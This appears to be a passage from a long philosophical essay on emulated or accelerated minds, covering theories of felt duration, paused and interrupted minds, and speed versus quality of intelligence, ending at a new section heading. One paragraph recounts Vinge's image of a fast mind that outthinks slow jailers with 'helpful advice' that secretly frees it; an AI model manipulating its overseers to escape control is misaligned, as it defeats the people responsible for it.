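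Van Gelder and Port are right that real thinking depends on time. A driver who needs a minute to decide whether to brake will hit the car in front, however good the decision. The problem is the mismatch between the driver's speed and the traffic's. Early home video games had to match the speed of the television in the same way, because the set's beam drew a new line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds and the program had to have each line ready in time. Doubling the speed of the console alone would have scrambled the picture. If the television's speed had doubled too, the same game would have run twice as fast, and only the player would have had trouble keeping up.

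Dynamical models give the same result, even though they contain time from the start. Suppose a set of equations gives the rate at which everything in a mind and its surroundings changes. A uniform speed-up multiplies all the rates by *k*, so

state of the fast mind at time *t* = state of the original mind at time *k* × *t*.

The fast mind goes through the same states in the same order. At *k* = 1,000, Sternberg's 38 milliseconds become 38 microseconds, but they take up the same share of the time needed to answer.

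The objection therefore shows that relative timing belongs in a theory of the mind, but not that absolute speed does. Mogensen cautiously concludes from it that, because experience unfolds in time, we should presume that an account of consciousness that leaves out time is incomplete. That is a good reason not to infer that two minds have identical experiences just because they run the same program, but it doesn't identify any specific way in which their experiences differ.

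### Rhythms and wiring

Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect duplicate makes sense. He suspects that the brain's large electrical rhythms are part of the basis of experience. A copy made of different material will always differ a little in its timing, and he sees no reason to assume that such differences have no effect on experience. He argues that if the process behind an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience does too, even if the person couldn't tell.

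At *k* = 1,000 the difference is much more than a millisecond, because the process behind a ten-minute headache lasts only 0.6 seconds. The two headaches are different experiences by Godfrey-Smith's standard, but according to the argument from identical steps, the person could not tell which one she was having. Both can be true, because a mind's experience might differ with its speed without the mind being able to notice.

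Godfrey-Smith's deeper objection is that an ordinary computer only simulates brain rhythms, by storing numbers that represent voltages and updating them quickly. He thinks a conscious system would need some version of the rhythm itself, with parts that physically affect one another in the right way. If he is right, an emulation on ordinary chips has no experience like ours at either *k* = 1 or *k* = 1,000.

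Engineers could try to build a device with real oscillations, but at *k* = 1,000 its alpha rhythm would have to run at about 10,000 cycles a second instead of ten. Brain tissue can't oscillate that fast, so they would need another material, which by Godfrey-Smith's reasoning would bring new differences. This would not refute Chalmers's principle, which, as Mogensen notes, is conditional: *if* another system has a brain's organisation, it has the brain's experiences. That could be true even if only brains can have that organisation.

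Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, also ties consciousness to the hardware. It identifies experience with how the parts of a physical system together constrain its past and future states. The relevant scale of space and time is the one at which this integration is greatest. For a brain, supporters expect a time scale of roughly tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Ordinary computers score low on this measure because each switch interacts directly with only a few others, so the machine amounts to a large number of tiny systems. In 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch concluded that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would not be conscious, and running it faster would not change that.

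Under the theory, chips whose circuits physically interact as neurons do, like the analogue ones from Heidelberg, are better candidates for consciousness. If engineers built a whole brain from such circuits and ran it at *k* = 1,000, a natural time scale of 100 milliseconds would presumably shrink to 0.1 milliseconds. But in the theory, what an experience is like is determined by the probabilities that one state leads to another, and a uniform speed-up does not change them. Each moment would then be just like a moment in the slow brain, with a thousand times as many in every clock second. So although the theory ties consciousness to a physical system at its own time scale, nothing in it would let this mind notice its speed.

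### Must an experience of a second last a second?

Ian Phillips has defended a principle that makes absolute duration look much more important. As Mogensen describes it, an experience that represents a temporal property, such as change, must have that property itself. This "mirroring" is plausible for order, since people usually hear the first note of a tune before the second. For duration, it would mean that an experience of a one-second note must last one second.

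Taken literally, the principle contradicts what most people expect of fast minds. Suppose the woman plays a one-second note on her simulated piano at *k* = 1,000. Her experience of the note lasts a millisecond, so it must be an experience of a millisecond, and her whole simulated hour must be an experience of 3.6 seconds. She would still say that the note lasted a second, because it matched her metronome.

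If a fast mind listened to a real piano, a one-second note would still take one second to hear, however fast the mind ran, so the experience would be of one second. Yet the listener would have nearly seventeen minutes' worth of thoughts during the note, and would probably call it endless.

A more modest version of the principle applies only to relative durations. If one note seems twice as long as another, the experience of it lasts twice as long. A uniform speed-up preserves these ratios, so the woman's experience of time would not change. Phillips may well prefer this version, because his account of accidents also measures events against the thoughts that accompany them. It is also easier to believe, because nobody recognises a second without a clock, a pulse or a train of thought to compare it with. On the literal version, two people could go through the same states and agree about every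 comparison, yet one would experience durations a thousand times longer than the other's.

Another option, open to people who hold the atomic view of experience, is to reject mirroring altogether. Mogensen observes that an experience of a round, red patch is neither round nor red, and an experience of something continuous may not itself be continuous.

### Slowed, paused and interrupted minds

The argument from identical steps also applies to slowing the simulation down. If the engineers ran the woman a thousand times slower, her simulated hour would take 42 days, and she would notice nothing. If they stopped the computer after step 18 million and restarted it a century later, she would turn the page without noticing the gap.

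Greg Egan explores these possibilities in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). Because computers in the novel are slow, even the fastest emulated people, whom Egan calls Copies, run seventeen times slower than people with bodies. One character, Paul Durham, experiments on a Copy of himself. As the Copy counts to ten, Durham first leaves longer gaps between the Copy's successive states, and in later trials has the computers produce them out of order. Every count seems normal to the Copy.

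A mind would presumably experience nothing during a pause, and Mogensen explains that nobody would notice the gap because no one is there to register it. But in discussing whether perception comes in frames, he also describes the possibility that consciousness holds each content until the next one replaces it, as a liquid crystal screen holds a picture. A paused computer still has the brain's last state in its memory. If a stored state were enough for experience, the woman might spend the century hearing a single instant of birdsong and know nothing about it afterwards. Chalmers's account makes this unlikely, because functional organisation is a pattern of interaction and the parts of a paused emulation are not interacting.

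A person could also run in bursts. A computer capable of *k* = 1,000 could run her for one millisecond in every second and serve other customers the rest of the time, so that she averaged normal speed. Hanson's slower ems, who share processors, might live like this. If her speech were smoothed somewhat, a visitor would think she was running at *k* = 1, though her processes would run at *k* = 1,000 during each burst. She couldn't tell the difference between this and running steadily. The difference would matter a great deal to someone who measures experience by the clock, because an 80-year life of this kind contains only 29 days of activity.

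Durham's shuffled states differ from a pause. To produce state 500 before state 499, a computer would normally have to calculate them in order first and then read them back from storage. Chalmers would not accept the playback as a run of the same computation, because he requires each state to cause the next reliably, so that a different state would have led to a different successor. During the playback, altering state 499 would not change state 500. The shuffled recording therefore loses the functional organisation that a slowed or paused mind keeps.

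Durham then concludes that a mind needs no computer, because its states already exist, scattered through the dust of the universe. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued similarly that, under a suitable labelling, almost any object goes through the states of a simple program. Chalmers gives Putnam the same reply, that a sequence of states with the right labels is not enough because each state must cause the next.

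Language models already work in bursts. Murray Shanahan, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), considers how strange subjective time would have to be for such a system, whose processing can halt between words or wait indefinitely for a user's reply. Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness* (2025), notes that different data centres may handle successive parts of a single conversation, and considers the possibility that any consciousness involved comes in brief flickers. The argument from identical steps shows that an emulated person could not tell an interrupted run from a continuous one, but she is a copy of somebody who had a continuous stream of consciousness. A language model is not a copy of such a person, so the argument cannot show that its flickers would join into a stream.

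## What would make time longer for a fast mind?

An emulated person who can't detect her own speed might still experience more time in each clock hour than we do. Asking her wouldn't settle it, because if she had always run fast, she would, like Mogensen's hummingbird, find her ordinary day neither fast nor slow. So if an hour is longer for her than for us, it isn't obvious what makes it longer.

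Mogensen suggests starting with how one person's mind differs between occasions when time seems to slow down and when it doesn't. If psychologists found out what changes, they could compare its usual level in people, animals and emulations. He adds that several things may be involved, so the apparent slowing of time in a car crash could need a different explanation from a fly's quick eyesight.

Droit-Volet and Wearden found that, for short durations, the felt speed at which time passes was unrelated to explicit estimates of duration. In *The emergence of subjective temporality*, Bellingrath (2024) distinguishes these two from each other and from the width of the present moment, but in his computer model of time perception he assumes that a slow passage of time corresponds to a long estimate. That may be good enough for a model.

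### Quickly and Slowly

Lee makes the question precise by imagining two people, Slowly and Quickly. Slowly experiences a one-second event the way Quickly experiences a two-second event, and the same goes for every other duration and speed that both can perceive. For example, Slowly experiences a tap that drips once a second the way Quickly would experience one that drips every two seconds. The names describe how fast things seem to happen, so Slowly has the faster brain. An emulation that watched our world at *k* = 2 would be Slowly, and an ordinary person beside it would be Quickly.

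A viewer who falls for the oddball illusion sees a picture as lasting longer than it did, but Quickly and Slowly can both correctly perceive that the tap drips once a second. So the difference between them can't just be that one gets durations wrong. Lee compares it with seeing size. Perhaps people see how big a table is in relation to their own bodies, so that it looks larger to a child than to an adult although neither misjudges its width. Similarly, people might perceive how long an event lasts in relation to some process in their own brains. If that process runs twice as fast in Slowly as in Quickly, every event will take up twice as much of it for Slowly.

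Lee thinks that such pairs of people are possible. He disagrees with the most natural account of what makes them different.

### A built-in measure

On that account, experience has a length of its own, separate from clock time, and Slowly gets more of it per second than Quickly does. This is the phenomenal metric. Lee attributes the idea, "or something close to it", to the philosopher Barry Dainton. The supposed length has four features. It is part of what having an experience is like, it belongs to stretches of the stream of consciousness rather than to single moments, it measures those stretches at least roughly, and it has to do with how long they feel. Given such a measure,

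rate of flow = felt time ÷ clock time,

and Slowly's rate is twice Quickly's.

The best argument for the metric is that people seem to rely on it when making choices. Suppose someone can spend an hour of clock time in a simulated garden, either at normal speed or with herself and the garden running twice as fast. Most people would expect to get twice as much of the garden in the second case. Both visits take an hour by the clock, and no single moment need be different, so something else must account for the extra amount. A built-in length would account for it. Lee rejects the metric but admits that it suits preferences of this kind very well.

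Lee's first objection comes from illusions. If the whole stream had one metric, anything that stretched a sight would also stretch the sounds that came with it, but this did not happen in the oddball experiments. A defender could give each sense its own metric. Lee compares this to replacing a single sheet of rubber with separate rubber strips, and asks how many strips there are supposed to be. That's a fair question, but it matters less for an accelerated mind than for an illusion, because a uniform speed-up would stretch every strip, and so the whole stream, by the same factor, however many strips there were.

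### Experiences with parts and without

Lee has a more basic objection, which concerns how we experience change. On the extensional view, which Dainton defends, hearing three notes of a tune is a process made up of an experience of each note in turn, so it unfolds in time as the tune does. On the atomic view, one experience represents all three notes in order without having shorter experiences as parts. Similarly, a line of sheet music shows the order of the notes even though the whole line is on the page at once.

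An atom in this sense need not be instantaneous. The brain process behind it takes time, but the stages of that process are too brief to be experiences themselves. Atoms can also overlap, so the atomic view does not imply that experience comes in separate frames.

Lee, who holds the atomic view, argues for it from the way the brain extracts information about time. When a dot moves to the right, its successive positions produce successive signals in the eye. To register the movement, the visual system has to compare these signals, and it produces a single result that represents the movement as a whole. Lee thinks that our experience of movement depends on this result, and so represents the movement all at once. He only sketches the argument in *Subjective Duration*. Someone who holds the extensional view could accept the neuroscience and reply that such results follow one another in time,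 so an experience of a tune might still be a process with these results as its parts.

If Lee is right, the metric has nothing to measure, because how long something seems to last is a feature of each atom, and a long stretch of experience is only a series of atoms. Different atoms can even represent the same events in different orders. The brain can present a flash as coming before a beep and, a moment later, revise its estimate and present the beep as coming first. The whole stream would then have no single order of events in felt time, let alone a single length.

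The remaining sense of felt duration is how long an experience seems to have lasted when a person looks back on it. After an afternoon with a book, a reader has an impression of how long she has been reading. That impression is an atom, and it could be quite different in Quickly and Slowly. Lee concludes that a long experience has felt duration only in this sense, which depends on something outside the experience.

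Lee admits that this is hard to accept. The impression can change in the minutes after an event, and a person too disoriented to form one would have had an experience with no subjective length. If experiences have no length of their own, it is also unclear what the impression is about. Lee answers that it probably concerns a relation between clock duration and something in the subject, such as the speed of the brain processes that keep track of time. If so, Quickly and Slowly can both have accurate impressions of the same afternoon, because each impression relates the afternoon's clock duration to a different brain.

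### A film in one hour or two

Someone might object that Lee has overlooked how time feels at each moment. Perhaps Slowly feels time passing at a certain rate at every moment, and Quickly feels it passing faster.

Lee replies with an example in which Slowly watches a two-hour film and Quickly watches the same film sped up to one hour. Their experiences might match moment for moment, with Quickly's after ten minutes just like Slowly's after twenty. Lee seems to have mixed up the names. By his own definition, a film at normal speed looks slow to Slowly, so Slowly, not Quickly, would need the one-hour version for their experiences to match.

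The argument works just as well with the names exchanged. An emulated woman at *k* = 1,000 could watch the film in 7.2 seconds, if the computer fed it to her at the right speed, and have the same experiences in the same order as an ordinary viewer has in two hours. Neither viewer has a sensation that the other lacks, yet by the clock her experience flows a thousand times faster. Lee concludes that nobody feels the rate of flow itself.

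People who believe in the metric should agree with him about this, because they define the rate as felt time divided by clock time, and nobody feels clock time. They can still say the two viewings feel equally long, since each contains two hours of felt time.

### How much gets in

Slow-motion films suggest a different theory, that time is longer for a mind that takes in more information per second. This would explain the oddball illusion if Tse is right that attention lets the viewer notice more while the unexpected picture is on the screen. Eagleman and Pariyadath proposed in 2009 that the felt duration of a picture *is* the energy the brain uses to process it. The brain uses less energy on a picture it has just seen several times, so the repeated pictures seem short and the new one seems long by comparison. The theory is also compatible with the atomic view, because the information in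 a series of atoms can be added up.

It is much less clear what to add up. Lee lists four possible measures: how improbable the perceived scene was beforehand, which engineers measure in bits; the size of the brain's representation of it; how finely the senses divide space or time; and the number of noticeable events the brain could use to judge how much time has passed. One measure can be high while another is low. For example, each picture of random static on an old television is extremely improbable in its details, but nothing noticeable happens on the screen.

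Lee's main criticism applies to all four. He distinguishes what felt duration is from what the brain uses to estimate it. A driver without a watch might judge the length of a trip by the number of songs on the radio, but the trip doesn't consist of songs. In the same way, the brain may use the flow of information as a clock. Psychologists often picture such a clock as counting pulses and comparing the total with a stored record of how many usually arrive in a second. If the brain counts information instead, more information will make an event seem longer, as the experiments found, even though felt duration is something else.

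To separate information from the experience of duration, Lee imagines a creature with rich experience but no mechanism for tracking time. Its mind would process plenty of information, but nothing would seem long or short to it. A second creature, with a dedicated internal clock that didn't depend on information, would perceive durations perfectly well. So information is neither sufficient nor necessary for experiencing duration. This seems right about the *perception* of duration, but information could still be a measure of how much experience someone has, and Lee himself thinks it reasonable to want experiences that are rich in it.

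He also points out that closing your eyes cuts off most of the information that reaches your mind, yet time doesn't speed up, and it doesn't when you take off your glasses either. Hearing divides time much more finely than vision does, but time doesn't pass more slowly in what you hear than in what you see. A defender could reply that thoughts and sounds fill the gap when you close your eyes. The comparison between hearing and vision is harder to answer because one person hears and sees at the same time.

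### One frame, one unit

If conscious perception came in frames, counting would be easier. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme developed a theory of this kind in 2014. As Mogensen describes it, each frame presents one specious present, and whatever appears in a frame seems to take one unit of time. A longer event seems as long as the rough number of frames it fills:

felt duration in units = frames per second × clock duration in seconds.

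This is von Baer's idea of counting moments, with a modern account of what a moment is. Herzog and colleagues' results suggest a rate of about two frames a second. At that rate, a minute of birdsong lasts 120 frames. If a uniform speed-up also accelerates whatever produces the frames, the same minute lasts 120,000 frames for a listener at *k* = 1,000.

The theory has a unit, which is its great advantage over the metric and the information theory. Some evidence also supports it. People sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards in steady light, as wagon wheels do in films, which suggests that vision takes samples as a camera does. Mogensen also mentions a version of the experiment with displaced lines, in which the displacements came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled out, but the third did not combine with them, even though the second and third were much closer together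 than the first two. We would expect this if the brain closes one window and opens another, rather than continuously averaging over the recent past.

But if White is right to doubt that perception comes in frames, there may be no frames to count, and the theory would then give no duration for anything.

William James observed that consciousness does not seem chopped into bits, which also raises the question of how we could count frames we never notice. Mogensen proposes that the number of frames determines how much felt time there is, without anyone having to count them. A person whose frames came faster than usual would find out indirectly, by seeing details that normally blur, such as small corrections in a flying insect's path.

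It is also unclear why a frame should feel like one unit. Mogensen suggests that a defender could compare it with the metal bar that once defined the metre, which was a metre long by definition. The comparison works well enough within one mind, but it doesn't show that frames feel equally long in different minds. Two countries could each keep a bar called a metre, and the bars could have different lengths. Calling each frame a unit assumes that a frame feels as long to a fast mind as it does to us, which is the point in dispute.

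### Thoughts against events

The theories so far concern a quantity in the stream of experience. Cognitivists look instead at the relation between the events a person perceives and the thoughts she has meanwhile. On this view, events seem slow when thought speeds up and the events do not. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila 2012) and *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips 2013) both defend a theory of this kind.

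Phillips holds that people perceive how long an event lasts only in comparison with other events and with their own stream of thoughts, memories and mental images. He gives the example of a climber whose one-second fall seems to take ten. If she perceived a ten-second fall, and if experiences last as long as what they present, she would have to go on experiencing the fall for nine seconds after she hit the ground. On his theory, she has a one-second experience that contains an unusual amount of thought.

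The best evidence is that survivors of accidents tend to say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. According to Arstila, 68 per cent of the people in Noyes and Kletti's first survey and 61 per cent in their second said that their thoughts had speeded up, nearly as many as said that time had slowed. Phillips argues that if survivors had perceived either speed in absolute terms, they should have noticed only a slow world with normal thoughts, or only fast thoughts in a normal world. The double report makes sense if they perceived only how the two speeds compared. The same survivor can easily say that the world slowed down, taking her usual pace of thought as the standard, and that her mind sped up, taking the usual pace of events as the standard.

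Phillips thinks the same comparison might explain time distortions in ordinary life. Fevers, stimulant drugs and trains of rapid clicks all make events seem longer. Psychologists usually say that they speed up an internal clock, but they may speed up thought too. In one experiment, people did arithmetic faster when they heard clicks. A faster clock alone would be of little use in an emergency. Phillips notes that if a sabre-toothed tiger merely *looks* slow, its victim has no more time to escape, whereas someone who thinks faster can plan a better escape in the time available. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, because doing better on a mental test isn't the same as having more thoughts per second.

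Arstila adds that thinking fast is not enough to make the world seem slow. A person also needs a sense of what speed is normal. Someone who has never seen a robot turn champagne bottles, for example, can't tell whether it is working quickly. Arstila thinks this sense of normal speed adapts to current conditions, and cites a patient with Parkinson's disease whose movements had become very slow but seemed normal to him unless he looked at a clock.

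A mind that is always fast might also adapt. In its first hours at *k* = 1,000, the street outside would seem almost frozen. After years of processing time, the mind might come to see the street as we see clouds, which we don't usually think of as moving in slow motion. But the patient's case suggests only that people can adapt to a modest change of speed.

Cognitivism is hard to apply to minds that differ a lot. Mogensen doubts that thought comes in natural units, and says that comparing the amount of thought in two very different minds may be like asking whether more electric charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This is a serious problem for comparing people with bees, but not for comparing a person with an exact emulation, which has the same thoughts sooner. The theory also doesn't apply to animals whose eyes differ from ours in speed but whose thoughts, as far as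 we know, do not.

Lee objects that thinking, however fast, does not by itself produce an experience of duration. The brain would need a mechanism that used the amount of thought to measure time, and thought would be one more cue to duration. Phillips might reply that we are directly aware of our own thoughts and of how they line up with events, so no hidden mechanism is needed. Whether people really have this awareness seems to be an open question.

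### What there is time to do

In a 2016 book, which Mogensen discusses in a note, the philosopher Simon Prosser proposed that how fast an event seems depends on the actions a person perceives as possible in relation to it. His theory builds on the idea that perceiving something partly involves perceiving what one could do about it, so that a cup looks graspable and a gap in a fence looks passable. A skilled tennis player has several possible shots as the ball comes towards her, and it might well seem slower to her than to a beginner who can barely get the racket up.

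Mogensen treats the theory as a relative of cognitivism, but the two give different results for a fast mind in a slow body. Suppose the emulated woman at *k* = 1,000 controls a robot that moves at human speed, and someone drops a cup from a height of one metre. The fall takes 0.45 seconds, which gives her seven and a half minutes to think. But the robot's arm needs about half a second to reach the cup, so she can't catch it. Her only advantage over an ordinary person is that she saves the fifth of a second or so that people need to react. If only bodily actions count, the cup should seem to her to fall not much slower than usual. That is very hard to believe, given how long she has to think during the fall.

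Prosser could count mental actions, such as moving one's attention from the cup to the floor and back, which the fast thinker could do hundreds of times during the fall. But then Prosser's theory is hardly different from Arstila's, since Arstila also thinks that people notice their own speed by how quickly they can shift attention, start an action or respond.

### One emulation in two worlds

The theories are easier to compare when applied to the same mind. Suppose engineers run the emulated woman at *k* = 1,000 for one clock hour. She could spend it in our world, watching an ordinary room through a fast camera and moving the human-speed robot, or in a simulated house and garden that run at the same speed as she does. Either way, the hour contains 42 days of processing.

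| What determines felt duration | The clock hour in our world | The clock hour in an equally fast simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in metric that keeps pace with processing | Contains 1,000 hours of felt time | Contains 1,000 hours of felt time |
| Only how long it seems afterwards (atomic view) | Probably seems to have lasted weeks | Seems to have lasted six weeks |
| Information from the senses | Little longer than for us | 1,000 times as long as for us |
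| Number of frames | 1,000 times as many as for us | 1,000 times as many as for us |
| Pace of thought compared with events | Events seem extremely slow, at least at first | Events seem to take their usual time |
| Possible bodily actions | Events seem only slightly slow | Events seem to take their usual time |

Some of these entries depend on choices that the theories leave open. A defender could tie the metric to the clock instead of to processing, much as Bergson let consciousness keep its own pace, and the hour would then contain one hour of felt time in both worlds. The information theory gives a low figure for our world because hardly anything happens in the room. Her camera takes a thousand times as many pictures as an ordinary one, but each is almost identical to the last. If her thoughts also count as information, the figure rises, perhaps to a thousand. Her impression on looking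 back is hard to predict in our world, because weeks of staring at a nearly motionless room might leave few memories to judge by.

The theories agree most closely about the simulated house, where none of them gives any reason to think that her kettle will seem slow to boil. The boiling takes up as much of the metric and as many frames as it would at normal speed, and she has as many thoughts while it happens and as much time to fetch the milk. They mostly agree about our world too, where a dropped cup should seem to her to fall very slowly, unless felt duration depends only on new information from the senses or on what her body can do.

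They disagree about how the hour in the simulated house compares with one of ours. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case of an Earth where everything happens twice as fast. Phillips says that Oscar on our Earth and Fast Oscar on the other would be "phenomenal twins", with exactly the same experience of duration. Peacocke uses the case to argue the opposite, and Chalmers, in a reply to him, leans towards Phillips's side. Someone who believes in a metric tied to processing could accept that the twins' days feel equally long and add that Fast Oscar has two days for each of Oscar's. Phillips can agree about the two days, but he thinks neither twin experiences an absolute length.

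Phillips credits Lee with the point that a gradual change needs more careful thought. Suppose Oscar stays awake while his whole world slowly accelerates to double speed. If his minutes came to feel different from the ones he remembers, the change would be as hidden as the one in Bergson's shortened day. A purely relative theory has the advantage that it has no such hidden difference to explain.

Kurzweil's thousand scientists are all equally fast and presumably work with equally fast computers, so they are closer to the woman in the simulated house than to the woman watching the room. Their equipment and colleagues would seem to move at the usual pace, so if their year contains a millennium of felt time, it is because experience has a metric or a frame count that rises with *k*.

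## Does speed alone change the quality of thought and feeling?

Kurzweil's scientists could live through a millennium in a year and still think no better than before. Vinge (1993) raised this doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* by imagining a dog with a vastly sped-up mind. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" and clearly expected the answer to be no.

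At *k* = 1,000, the dog would live its thousand years in one calendar year. If its surroundings were simulated at the same speed, it would go through the same steps as an ordinary dog that somehow lived for a thousand years. So the question is what a dog could learn in about eighty dog lifetimes. It would probably learn every smell in the garden, but it's hard to see why it would ever prove a theorem. The world's hundreds of millions of dogs together gain about a thousand years of experience every minute, but this doesn't answer Vinge's question because each dog starts from scratch.

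Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the example of the dog to argue against people who expect machines to become superintelligent because silicon is faster than neurons. A dog that thinks faster, he wrote, is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubted that speed could replace them. But a human emulation could fit ten years of chess practice into less than four days, given equally fast opponents. Walsh's doubt is more convincing for skills that depend on the real world, since a fast doctor still has to wait for patients to recover.

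The history of computing supports Walsh on the main point. Around 2010 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that machines were already far faster than the human mind but nowhere near intelligent. Computers can now do much that he would have called intelligent, yet their chips' clock rates have hardly changed. Most of the progress came from larger neural networks, more training data and better programs, with many more processors working at once.

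### Fast enough for the world

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, but only speed relative to the surroundings. He was replying to John Searle, who held that running a program could never by itself give a machine a mind. Dennett imagined two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one could steer a body through the world, and Dennett thought we might reasonably call only that one "literally a mind".

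He did not think anything special happens above some critical speed. If everything that mattered in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, a thinker could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. On this account, the emulated woman in her simulated house is exactly as intelligent at *k* = 1,000 as at *k* = 1, because her kettle and her visitors have sped up with her.

In our world she would have an advantage, but for many tasks it soon levels off. A driver at 50 kilometres an hour who takes a second to notice a danger and decide to brake travels 14 metres in that second, then about 14 more while the car stops. At *k* = 10 the first distance shrinks to 1.4 metres, and at *k* = 1,000 to 1.4 centimetres, but the car still takes about 14 metres to stop, so the first tenfold speed-up brings almost all of the benefit.

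For tasks that consist only of thinking, the advantage keeps growing. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over several years of his own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" for them that would also set him free. Three years for him would be about a minute and a half for the jailers. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" because it is only a human-level mind running faster.

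### Speed and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define the latter as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. For example, giving someone who can't recognise faces more time to look at them would not solve the problem.

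*Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of the same chapter, raises the objection that a difference in quality may just be a difference in speed. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. If a superior mind is a program, a human could run it, though very slowly. At one step a second, a billion steps would take 32 years, but at a speedup of *k* = 1,000,000 they would take 17 minutes.

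The objection holds for producing answers but not for understanding them. Searle's best-known example is a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Some of his critics reply that the man and book together understand Chinese, but they don't usually claim that the man does. Similarly, someone who worked through a superior mind's program by hand could write down its discoveries without grasping them. Working faster would not help, because the steps would mean no more to them. Still, humans could follow the rule book and a dog couldn't, which is a good reason to think that humans have crossed an important threshold.

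Chalmers builds the distinction into his definitions, so that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence. He also gives an example in which both increase. Each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations,

speed = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the original

intelligence = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original.

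This takes just under four years by the clock. Without the increases in speed it would take twenty, but the tenth machine would be just as intelligent, because the gains in intelligence come from the improvements in design.

### What the extra time is for

The usual reply to the fast-dog argument is that a human-level mind could use its extra time to improve itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions two versions. One, from the researcher Kaj Sotala, is that a machine might quickly develop better mental representations. A chess master sees threats and plans where a beginner sees separate pieces, so a beginner who thinks a thousand times longer about one move may still lose, but might win after spending that time studying. The other is that brain emulation undermines the argument, presumably because engineers who copy a human brain start with something much better than a dog's.

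Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if somebody "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. A dog can't do the rewiring itself, but a human emulation might study its own brain, find a change that improved its memory, try the change on a copy and keep it if it worked. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that a merely fast mind could eventually do whatever a better mind can in this way, by building one or becoming one.

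We can separate the effect of speed from the effect of how the time is used by giving an unaccelerated mind the same amount of processing time. A student who studies for a thousand years at *k* = 1 becomes the same person as one who does the same studying in a year at *k* = 1,000, provided each student's surroundings run at the student's speed. The change therefore comes from the studying. Speed matters only because people die long before they can study for a thousand years, and because somebody else may first solve a problem they are working on.

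Walsh doubts that the studying would achieve as much as enthusiasts expect. Being good at a task, he points out, is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. The improvements might also shrink. If the first raises a mind's intelligence by half and each later one adds half as much as the one before,

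1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

so the mind never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. Running a thousand times faster would bring it close to that limit a thousand times sooner, but would not raise the limit. Nobody knows whether improvements to a human mind would shrink like this, so the fast-dog argument doesn't show that a fast human would stay at human level. It does show that someone who expects more than that has to explain what the mind would do with its time.

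### Seventeen hours of fear

Feelings depend on slow chemistry as well as quick signals between neurons, so they are more likely than thoughts to be disrupted if engineers speed up only part of a mind. The table shows how much thinking a woman would do during some ordinary discomforts if her thinking ran at *k* = 1,000 while her hormones, moods, hunger and bodily sensations kept their old pace.

| Discomfort | Length by the clock | Thinking meanwhile at *k* = 10 | Thinking meanwhile at *k* = 1,000 |
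|---|---|---|---|
| An itch | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| A wave of fear | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Hunger before a late lunch | 2 hours | 20 hours | 83 days |
| A bad mood | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years |

The fear would also arrive late. Suppose she sees a figure at the window, and her adrenaline takes ten seconds to reach her heart. In that time she can think for nearly three hours and work out that the figure is a coat on a hook. Her heart then pounds for what feels to her like almost 17 hours, although she knows there is nothing to fear.

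Whether she is *afraid* for 17 hours depends on what fear is. William James thought that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body, so on his view she is. Philosophers who treat emotions as judgements would say that her fear ended when she recognised the coat, and that the rest is an unpleasant physical state, like the effect of too much coffee. Either way, the physical state would interfere with her thinking for a long time. If she measures events against her own thoughts, as cognitivists believe, the pounding would also seem to drag badly.

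Her thoughts could make things worse. Worrying releases stress hormones, and their level in the blood settles at

hormone level = amount released per second × average time it stays in the blood.

In a uniform speed-up, a worried person's body both releases and clears the hormone *k* times faster, so its level doesn't change. In the partial speed-up, she has a thousand times as many worried thoughts per second, but her body still clears the hormone at the old rate. If each thought released the usual amount, the level would rise a thousandfold. Her glands would run out of the hormone long before that, but they might well release it at their maximum rate whenever she was slightly anxious.

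If her thoughts sped up but her moods did not, a bad mood that would ordinarily affect a day's decisions and then pass would last for 2.7 years of thinking, which would make it more like a character trait. The same goes for good moods. If instead her feelings were fast and her thoughts ordinary, a minute of joy would be over in 60 milliseconds, probably before she noticed what she was happy about.

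A uniform speed-up avoids all this. The wave of fear takes 60 milliseconds by the clock, and she has only a minute's worth of thoughts while it lasts, as she did before. Engineers would have to speed up her simulated glands, blood and stomach by the same factor as her neurons, or at least imitate their effects on the brain.

Kurzweil's merger of brain and machine looks much more like a partial speed-up. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. The cloud connection he described in 2024 might speed up some of their thinking, but it would not change their adrenal glands, their stomachs or the deeper parts of their brains. If the digital part waits for the biological part, their feelings will last as long relative to their thoughts as they do now,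 and the person as a whole will be hardly any faster. If it runs ahead, the digital part will have much more time to think about each fear that arises in the biological part.

Slowing down would solve the problem, at least for short waves of feeling. The woman could turn her thinking down to normal speed until her heart stopped pounding. The fear would then last a minute, but she would lose 17 hours of thinking time. Kurzweil might also reply that the biological part will eventually become too small a share of the person to matter, or that people will replace it altogether. The merger would then lead to a uniform speed-up, but only after a long period in which people's thoughts ran faster than their bodies.

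### A lifetime every month

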